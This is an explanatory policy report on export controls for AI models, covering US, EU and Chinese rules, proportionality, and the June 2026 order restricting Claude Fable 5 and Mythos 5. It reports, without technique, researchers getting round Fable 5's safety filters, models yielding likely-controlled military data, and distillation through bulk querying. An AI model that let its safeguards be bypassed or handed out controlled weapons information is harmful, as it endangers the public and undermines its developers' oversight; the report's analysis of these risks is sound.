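# Export Controls on AI Models and Proportionality Between Users of Different Risk

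## How export controls work and what proportionality requires

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or on sharing them with foreigners. Governments use these controls mainly to keep weapons, and the materials and know-how needed to make them, away from hostile states and armed groups. The exporter usually needs a licence, which means a government office must review and approve the transaction before it goes ahead. For decades the controls covered items such as machine tools, chemicals and sensors, and only recently have they extended to AI models. In June 2026 the US government for the first time applied an export control to access to running models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic offers over the internet.

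The same general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and find security holes, and most of its users mean no harm. How far a control can restrict the few dangerous users without restricting everyone else equally depends on the legal tools available and on what restrictions count as proportionate to the risk.

### The US system

In the United States, the State Department controls arms exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian uses and military, terrorist, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement uses. BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and explains their scope in the opening part, *General Information*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act) now provides the legal basis for the regulations. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export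 Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) reports that Congress and the executive have struggled for decades to balance national security with export competitiveness.

The 2018 Act (chapter 58 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, 2021) defines its terms broadly. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An export includes any transmission out of the country, so sending an email attachment abroad can be one. If a buyer abroad then passes the item to a new user in the same country, or puts it to a new use, that is an "in-country transfer" and may need its own permission. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

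Although jurisdiction is wide, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that "a relatively small percentage" of exports require a licence application. Three kinds of rules determine which ones do.

### Lists, uses and users

A list-based control starts with the item being exported. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a code (an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN) and usually a set of technical parameters. The exporter matches its product to an entry and then looks up the destination. For instance, a company that makes thermal cameras above a certain performance must apply for a licence before shipping one to many countries, whether the buyer is a fire service or an arms factory. Officials consider the difference between those buyers only when they decide the application.

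An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. Section 744.22 of the EAR, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is a strict example. As amended in 2022, it requires a licence for any item under BIS's jurisdiction, listed or not, if the exporter knows that someone intends it for a "military-intelligence end use" in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries under heavy US restrictions. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial. The same section contains an end-user control, which depends on the recipient. It covers the intelligence arms of those countries' armed services, such as Russia's GRU, wherever they are. An office computer that anyone else could buy freely needs a licence if it is going to the GRU. Neighbouring sections apply the same kinds of control to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons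 programmes.

Rule-makers can also combine the approaches by listing an item but requiring a licence only for certain uses or users. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a licence for certain general-purpose microprocessors only if the chip was meant for a military use or a military user in a group of countries that included China and Russia. A university in Shanghai could buy the same chip without that licence.

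For AI, the distinction is between model-level and use-level controls. A model-level control applies to a named model or a class of models, whatever the user intends to do with it. Examples would be a Commerce Control List entry for models above some threshold, or an order that names a single product. Use-level controls include both end-use and end-user rules, which allow a model to be transferred freely unless the transfer involves a listed purpose or recipient.

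### Exceptions, deemed exports and letters

Even when an export control applies to an AI model regardless of who uses it, officials can distinguish between users through exceptions and individual licensing decisions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License exceptions* page defines a licence exception as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. An everyday example is the exception for luggage, set out in the eCFR's *Baggage (BAG)* as it stood in August 2026. An engineer flying to a conference may carry the tools of her trade, including a laptop, if she owns them, takes only "usual and reasonable" quantities, does not plan to sell them and brings them home. If the laptop holds controlled technical data, she must also be a citizen, permanent resident or protected person and take precautions such as using a password or a secure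 connection. No official examines her case, because the exception relies on these conditions instead of an individual judgement about risk.

Under section 734.13 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, a company that shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign person makes a "deemed export" even if both are in the United States. The rules treat the technology as going to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. The term "foreign person" broadly covers organisations not set up under US law and people who are not US citizens, permanent residents or protected persons such as refugees. For example, an American chip company that wants to show a controlled production process to an Indian engineer it employs on a work visa needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to India.

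The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require a separate application for each person. The employer must supply the person's passport and visa, education and work history with any gaps explained, publications, military service, and an account of what the person will do with the technology; "for research purposes" is not enough. BIS's policy is to approve the application unless there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorised uses or users, provided the employer accepts the conditions. This kind of person-by-person risk assessment has long been part of US export law. It suits a company with a handful of foreign engineers, but an internet service with a very large number of foreign customers could hardly file such an application for each one.

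Nationality also determines whether export controls apply. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, recalls that in the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it at home. Export law gives no obvious basis for stopping a US citizen from using an American product inside the country.

The last tool is the is-informed letter. BIS can write to one company in confidence and tell it that it now needs a licence for specified transactions, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. In an ordinary case, under section 744.9 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), BIS may tell an exporter that it needs a licence to supply cameras and related sensors to particular customers, because there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will be diverted or end up inside military equipment. Letters let the government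 act quickly on new information without rewriting a rule for the whole industry. A letter of this kind is also narrow because it covers only certain buyers, but is-informed letters don't have to be narrow, and the one issued in June 2026 covered a whole model.

### The four-part test

Proportionality is the idea that a public authority should not restrict people more than its purpose warrants. Lawyers usually break it into four questions:

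1. Is the aim legitimate?
2. Does the restriction serve that aim at all?
3. Would a milder measure do as well?
4. Does the benefit outweigh the burden?

Proportionality developed as a legal principle in Prussia in the late nineteenth century, when administrative courts limited the police to measures that a danger required. After the Second World War, the German Federal Constitutional Court made it a general check on laws that limit basic rights. In its landmark pharmacy judgment of 1958, the Court struck down a Bavarian law that limited the number of pharmacies on the theory that too much competition would make pharmacists careless with medicines. Bavaria had used the law to refuse a man permission to open a pharmacy. The Court accepted public health as an aim but was not persuaded that free entry endangered it, and pointed to gentler means, such as rules on the sale of medicines themselves.

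The test passed from Germany into the law of what is now the European Union, partly through a case about an export licence. In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), a German trading firm had lost part of a deposit because it had not exported all the maize meal its licence covered. The European Court of Justice examined whether the deposit system was a disproportionate burden and upheld the system. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the Court gave the test its familiar form: when several measures are suitable, the authority must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aims.

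Two features of the test matter for AI models. The first is that, under the third question, the milder measure has to work *as well* as the stricter one. If checking customers' identities would burden users less than a ban but let more attackers through, it would not make the ban fail the third question. Under the fourth question, someone would then have to decide how much extra risk is worth how much extra access. The second feature is deference. In *Fedesa* the Court said it would overturn such a policy choice only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate. In *Leifer* (1995), which grew out of a prosecution for unlicensed deliveries of chemical plant and products to Iraq, it accepted that a state may, depending on the circumstances, make an exporter prove civilian use, or refuse a licence for goods objectively suited to military use. Proportionality gives the argument a structure, but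 European judges have often sided with governments on security matters.

US export law does not apply this test as such, so judging an American control by it means using an outside standard. American constitutional law has similar tests, such as "narrow tailoring" when a law restricts speech, but an exporter cannot require BIS to answer the four questions before it imposes a control.

### What the 2018 Act requires

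Congress did write limits of its own, and some of them come close to requiring proportionality. Under section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, US policy is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" for certain purposes. These are to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, and to further foreign policy significantly or fulfil international obligations. Later paragraphs call for national security controls tailored to "core technologies" and other items capable of posing a serious threat, and for a system that is transparent, predictable and timely. Congress also recognised that controls are generally less effective when one country alone applies them to items widely available abroad. The final paragraph allows the government to use its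 authority only to further all these objectives.

Section 4813 of the U.S. Code also requires the Commerce Department to set up a process for assessing whether foreign items of comparable quality are available in sufficient quantity to make a control ineffective.

Section 4817, also in the U.S. Code, concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Agencies must work together to identify these technologies, with a period for public comment, and must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls may affect its development in the United States, and how effective controls are at limiting its spread. The Commerce Department then sets controls on the identified technologies, and may use interim controls such as a notice to a single company. When it chooses the level of control, it must consider which countries are already under restriction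 and the technology's potential end uses and end users. The department does not have to require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that the company generally makes available to its customers.

Set beside the four questions, the provisions line up as follows.

| Question | Nearest provision | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim? | § 4811(1) and (2): military potential, weapons proliferation, terrorism, attacks on critical infrastructure, foreign policy | Very little; the range of aims is broad |
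| Does it serve the aim? | §§ 4811(6), 4813(a)(6), 4817(a)(2)(B) | Officials must consider effectiveness, not prove it |
| Milder measure? | § 4811(1), "only to the extent necessary"; § 4811(2)(G), tailoring | Tailoring is by technology, not by user |
| Benefit above burden? | §§ 4811(1) and (3), 4817(a)(2)(B) | The burdens that count are American ones |

The last row shows the widest gap. The harms that Congress told officials to weigh are those to the US economy, US technological leadership and development inside the United States. A hospital in Lyon that loses a useful tool counts only as a lost customer. A European proportionality test, by contrast, starts with the loss to the person the measure restricts.

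The limits in section 4811 work mostly as instructions to officials, because companies have difficulty enforcing them in court. Section 4821 exempts most functions under the Act from the ordinary procedures for federal rule-making and from the usual route to judicial review. A company may still argue that an order violates the Constitution or falls entirely outside the statute. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), a federal appeals court heard and rejected a claim that BIS had exceeded its powers. A complaint that a control is merely broader than "necessary" is much harder to pursue.

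Officials have also not always moved quickly to carry out what Congress asked. Rafaelof (2021), in *Unfinished Business*, found that nearly three years after the Act became law, the list of emerging and foundational technologies was significantly delayed and there was little clarity about how it would be drawn up. Without a settled list, companies had less warning of what BIS might control next.

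### The European Union's rules

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has a similar structure. An annex lists controlled items by technical parameters, and exporters need an authorisation to send them out of the EU. "Catch-all" clauses cover unlisted items intended for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo, and a newer clause covers surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression. General authorisations serve roughly the same purpose as American licence exceptions. Member states' authorities issue individual licences and must consider the intended end use and the risk of diversion.

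The EU regulation differs in two ways that matter for AI models. First, its controls depend mainly on an item's destination, and it has no general deemed-export rule based on the nationality of a person inside the Union. Second, because it is EU law, the legislature that wrote it and the authorities that apply it must respect proportionality, and courts can review whether they do, even if only lightly.

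Neither system easily covers general-purpose models. Both draw on international lists that were built around particular goods. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, these lists generally cover software if its maker specially designed or modified it for a controlled item, and technology if it is "required" for the item's controlled performance. A model trained to steer a missile might qualify, but a general-purpose model is much harder to fit into these categories, though someone may still build it into a weapon. SIPRI argues that controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

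### One model, three users

Three people might each paste a few hundred lines of code into the same model and ask where the security flaws are. The first is a programmer at a hospital who wants to repair the patient records system. The second is a security tester hired by a bank to break into its network and report how she did it. The third wants to break into the hospital's network. Their requests may be identical, and the model may give them all the same answer.

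A list-based control on thermal cameras can rely on the fact that few people need a high-performance one, but a model-level control cannot, because almost everyone has a use for the model. If the rule covers all foreign persons, the programmer in Lyon needs a licence and an attacker in Ohio does not, which is why Christakis calls nationality a poor proxy for dangerous use. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* suggests, in part, regulating uses instead. That would avoid this result, but attackers hide how they intend to use the model. A rule that concerns only the model treats all three users alike. To separate them, a licensing officer or the company that runs the model would need evidence of who they are and what they intend, which the code they paste in does not provide.

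## What a control can attach to: weights, access or outputs

A government can restrict a general-purpose AI model's weights, hosted access to the model, or its outputs. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it without the developer's help. With hosted access, customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Outputs are the individual answers the model produces. The choice affects how closely a control can be tailored to an individual user, and whether anyone can undo a transfer if that user turns out to be dangerous.

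### Weights: the AI Diffusion Rule

A model's weights are a computer file that any recipient can easily copy. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that an adversary who holds the weights can run the model without restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. If officials later revoke the exporter's licence, they prevent further deliveries, but the recipient keeps the weights it already has. Officials may not even learn that a transfer took place. SIPRI notes that authorities see far less of electronic transfers than of goods crossing a border, and that they depend on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics to detect violations. Some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters at all.

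BIS first tried to control weights on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips. According to *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, the rule also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Sending these weights from the United States to any other country required a licence.

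The entry excluded open-weight models of any size. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, presumably because a licence requirement cannot stop people from getting capabilities they can already download. In January 2025 nobody knew of an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this second exclusion had little effect at first. Over time it would have raised the threshold for control whenever a developer released a stronger open-weight model.

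The only licence exception for weights, AI Authorization, was for companies whose own and ultimate parent's headquarters were both in 18 favoured places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The recipient had to certify that it would not pass the weights on for a prohibited use or to a prohibited user. It also had to promise not to rent computing power to companies from outside these places for training models of this class, unless BIS agreed. From January 2026 it would have had to keep the weights in a building that met set standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. BIS would start from a presumption of denial for a company based anywhere else.

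Companies from the 18 could share the controlled technology with their permanent regular employees of any nationality without a licence. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips under US jurisdiction, including those of a controlled model that a foreign company had trained further.

An engineering firm in Munich that wanted to run a controlled model on its own servers could therefore have qualified by signing the certificate and securing its server room, while a firm in Warsaw with the same plans would have faced a presumption of denial, even if its servers were more secure. The rule sorted recipients mainly by where they were headquartered, which is weak evidence of what a firm intends. The security conditions were better targeted, because a poorly guarded server is at risk of theft whoever owns it.

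The rule burdened ordinary users less than its worldwide scope suggests, because very few organisations need a copy of a frontier model's weights. A hospital programmer looking for flaws in a records system needs only the model's answers, so a control on weights does not affect her as long as the provider does not export the weights. So few organisations want a copy that a licensing officer has time to examine each one.

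Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it, saying that it had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review records. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the text and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. So there is no record of how officials would have handled applications for weights, or how often they would have approved one despite the presumption of denial.

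### Weights: China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The announcement already requires exporters of any technology on the draft list to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export it, and this requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

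Three kinds of transaction trigger registration: transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and a change that puts its owner or controller under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add others by notice, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. An exporter has to name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal.

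According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, the Manus case pushed forward the policy behind the change-of-control trigger. Manus developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by the American company Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026. Control of the technology could leave China through such a move and sale without anyone sending model weights across the border.

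The same article gives the draft thresholds. China would restrict the core technology of a large model if it met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, individual weights);
- the model ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The draft separately controls models according to their training data. It restricts the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibits the export of models trained on the more sensitive "core data". Elsewhere the catalogue is closer to a list of dangerous functions. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a Xinhua report by 谢 and 黄 (2026), gives two examples. China would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

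The ranking condition is unusual because a model can come under it, or escape it, when other models change rank. A laboratory whose model is eleventh in the world has no duty under that condition until a competitor drops down the list. The parameter threshold is more stable, but it measures size rather than danger. 荣 reports that three recent Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but meets the ranking condition.

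Whether the developer has published the model matters more in practice, because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose complete weights anyone can download, and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

Publishing a model for the first time would require a licence, but an automatic one. 谢 and 黄 report that the ministry's spokesperson described the procedure as close to approval on filing. An automatic licence would also be available when a Chinese company puts a restricted model on its own cloud servers overseas, where the ministry considers the risk easier to manage. Installing the model on someone else's servers abroad would require an ordinary licence.

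The registration system began working within days. On 22 October an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.com. Registration gives the ministry information but does not involve judging each recipient's risk.

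China's draft and the American rule both use the figure of 10²⁶ operations and broadly exempt open models. The American rule classified transfers mainly by where the recipient had its headquarters, while the Chinese draft classifies them by the type of deal and who will run the servers. The Chinese approach follows the risk more closely in one respect, because a developer that runs its model on its own machines can still cut off a customer who misuses it.

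Both governments nonetheless barely restrict the publication of model weights, the transfer that is hardest to reverse. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that once a developer has published the weights, anyone with the necessary computing power can use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks. Governments have reasons for the exemption, since openness helps researchers and small companies, and Xi Jinping has publicly encouraged it. Controls on weights can still delay the spread of closed models, but they do little to stop a dangerous user for whom an open model is good enough.

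### Access: is a prompt an export?

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers. A user in Lyon sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns an answer. If the provider learns that the user is an attacker, it can close the account the same day. It can also give one customer the full model and another a version with stricter filters. These are large advantages for proportionality, but it is unclear whether US export law covers the exchange at all.

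The dispute became urgent with the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cited provisions on military intelligence and emerging technology. The order treated it as an export to send or take the model out of the United States, or to release it to a foreign person anywhere. Use from abroad is hard to treat as an export because no part of the model leaves the country. For a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations require a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who chats with a model sees neither.

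When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review applies this to Fable and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a user's exchange with it as a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Giving a foreign national direct access to the weights, such as an Anthropic employee working with them has, probably is a release.

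BIS had also addressed cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power does not export anything simply because a customer abroad uses its machines. The company would need to consider export rules if it sent the customer controlled software or knowingly helped a weapons programme. In 2011 BIS concluded that the company therefore needs no deemed-export licence for the foreign engineers who maintain those machines. In 2014 it took a similar view of software that customers use remotely without downloading. A hosted AI model fits this pattern well, because the customer uses a program on someone else's computer and receives only the results.

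The opinions do not settle the matter, because BIS wrote them about services that ran a customer's calculations or ordinary business software, years before a hosted program could find security holes on request. A customer who rents computing power gets a general resource and has to bring the expertise, whereas a customer of Fable gets some of the expertise too. This difference is a good reason for Congress or BIS to change the rules, but a weaker reason to read the existing word "release" to mean something BIS had said it did not mean.

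Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a laboratory sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model then reproduces some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this to its models. Commerce could argue that if enough answers let a competitor rebuild much of the model, giving access ultimately amounts to handing over the technology.

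Harvard Law Review compares chat access to a model with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers execute. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make chat access one.

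The comparison is good but not perfect, since distillation has become a routine industrial technique that a determined laboratory can automate. Even if Commerce is right about distillation, the argument supports a narrower control than the one it imposed. Distilling a model takes bulk queries, often sent through many accounts, and the provider can look for that pattern. The programmer who pastes in a few hundred lines of hospital code is not distilling Fable. A licence requirement for bulk querying by rival laboratories would address the danger without restricting her.

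Anthropic could also argue that Fable is published software. Section 734.7 of the regulations takes widely disseminated software outside export control, and Harvard Law Review calls this "a plausible out" for the company. The difficulty is that Anthropic has never distributed the model itself. Customers can pay to use it but cannot obtain a copy to pass on. Still, to call access an export, Commerce must treat serving the model to a customer as a kind of dissemination. That would help Anthropic's argument, because it had been serving Fable to the general public.

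Other powers fit no better. The Treasury's sanctions office can regulate services as well as goods, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. But Congress has barred it from controlling "informational materials", and it has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic. A 2019 order on foreign threats to American information technology was designed for imports. Harvard Law Review concludes that no single regime squarely supports the June directive, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June 2026 challenges the treatment of access as a release.

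Congress could remove the doubt by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act lets the government control, alongside exports and in-country transfers. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, which went no further, and another in January 2026, which went to the Senate. Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies using American chips in foreign data centres. The bill is some evidence that the present statute leaves a gap, although legislators also write bills to confirm powers that an agency may already have. BIS's rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips still works through the hardware, requiring a licence for the data centre's chips rather than for the remote session.

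The Chinese ministry has taken the opposite position from the June order. Its spokesperson said that the catalogue would not cover access through programming interfaces, apps, websites and online software services, even when the underlying model is restricted. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment and exclude access through programming interfaces. A foreign developer who pays for a closed Chinese model by the query would therefore need no permission from Beijing, while Washington used its export rules to stop the equivalent American service.

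Legal doubt aside, access is the easiest of the three to take back. The provider can prevent further use, although it cannot erase what a user has already learned. How precisely it can restrict access depends on what it knows about its customers. If it has to establish only their nationality, the control will be as crude as one on weights and will affect far more people.

### Outputs: when one answer is the controlled item

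The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised a theory that avoids the argument about release. If someone abroad gets instructions from a model for making a controlled radar component, the instructions themselves may count as "technology" under the export rules, and the provider has plainly delivered them. Whether the user had access to the model in the legal sense would then not matter.

Just Security argues that existing law clearly supports controlling model outputs. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) define controlled technical data by what the information is for, and BIS's rules define technology in a similar way. Neither definition depends on whether an engineer or an AI model produced the text. A schematic for a missile guidance system is as useful to a hostile state when it comes from a model as when it comes from a leaked document.

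Researchers at the Law Reform Institute, who make this argument, worked with a specialist who had previously classified items for the State Department to test whether the problem is real. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories on the US list of military items, without using jailbreaks (tricks to get past a model's safeguards). Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything from the answers, so the test does not show how accurate the information is or how much it would help someone who already works on missiles.

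Just Security concludes that if a single answer can be an export, the exporter is the company that developed the model and offers it to the public, because the user is the recipient and the company decides which safeguards to install and who gets access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company may be liable even when a user tricked the model into answering.

Much of what models write about weapons is already public, and both BIS's rules and the ITAR exempt public information. But these exemptions would not cover every output. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that no one has published, and some sources that count as public under BIS's rules do not meet the ITAR's narrower test. A reply to one person is also not itself a publication, even if the model is open to everyone.

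This theory is attractive for proportionality because it would allow control request by request. The provider could answer the hospital programmer's question about her records system and a student's question about how radar works, but refuse the same student a detailed design for a military radar. Nobody would lose access to the whole model because of what someone else might ask. Licence requirements already vary with the recipient's country and nationality, so the provider could lawfully give one person an answer that it may not give another.

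Controls on outputs would be hard to apply. A specialist may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and a model would have to do it in the seconds before it replies. The decision also depends on the user's nationality and location. In an example from Just Security, the same information might go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can disguise their location and lie about their nationality. Filters that catch an open request for a bomb recipe may miss a controlled design inside a coding task or a piece of fiction.

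A cautious company could have its model refuse every question near a controlled subject, but those subjects include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing. The model would then be much less useful to engineers and students, and control of outputs, the most precise of the three controls, would become one of the least precise. Just Security therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones elsewhere, taking into account whether foreign models would give the same answer. For staff inside AI companies, who may use unreleased models without the usual safeguards, it suggests the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use: logs of what people ask, screening of personnel and regular audits.

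Output control is also limited because it depends on the content of the information, not the user's purpose. It suits missile designs, where the content itself is sensitive. A list of flaws in a hospital's software is not obviously information needed to make any controlled item, and a programmer and an attacker would receive the same list.

The theory does not support the June order either. Commerce named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Answers that the models have not yet generated are at most potential access to technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

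| What the control covers | Can anyone undo the transfer? | How finely can it fit the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hardly ever. The recipient can keep and copy the file after losing its licence. | By organisation. Officials can vet each recipient, but cannot supervise everyone who later uses its copy. |
| Hosted access | Largely. The provider can end further use at once, though users keep what they have learned. | By account, if the provider knows who holds it. A nationality rule gives up most of this precision. |
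| Outputs | Not for an answer already given. The provider can refuse the next one. | By request in principle. In practice, limited by errors in classifying answers and identifying users. |

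## The June 2026 control on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Anyone could use Fable 5, but filters redirected requests about hacking, chemistry, biology or distillation to an older, weaker model, as Uren explains in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026).

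The safety of the public release depended largely on those filters. If someone found a general way around them, anyone with a Fable account would have the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic had said at launch that any such filter could probably be bypassed, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts.

### From release to shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, it called administration officials to report that its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs Friday's events from unnamed sources on both sides. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.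 At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and offered no further details. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump approved the decision.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it now needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce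 Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The control took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user, including Americans. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., while the company's other models kept running.

### How Commerce lifted the control

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick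 reserved the right to change the list at any time, and he left the control on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because Commerce had approved its users by name.

On 30 June a third letter withdrew the control on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic were to "fail to adhere to its commitments". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after about 18 days offline. According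 to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had used the time to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

### The legal grounds

The first letter was an is-informed letter. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the letter: the military-intelligence provision in section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, and the emerging-technology provision in section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code.

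The military-intelligence provision lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when the item poses an unacceptable risk of serving a military-intelligence end use in a listed country or reaching one of those countries' military-intelligence agencies. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025) defines the end use narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other military items in support of such an agency. The provision doesn't cover a criminal gang that breaks into a hospital's computers for ransom, however much harm the gang does, or the hospital programmer in Lyon.

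Lutnick nonetheless used it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Commerce can argue that any foreign account could give a hostile agency access. Officers of Russia's GRU would be unlikely to open an account from Moscow in their own names, but they could use a front company in Lyon or a stolen login in Toronto. Anthropic already blocked access from hostile countries, so a letter confined to the listed countries might have added little. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some public basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds that ignores country and end use.

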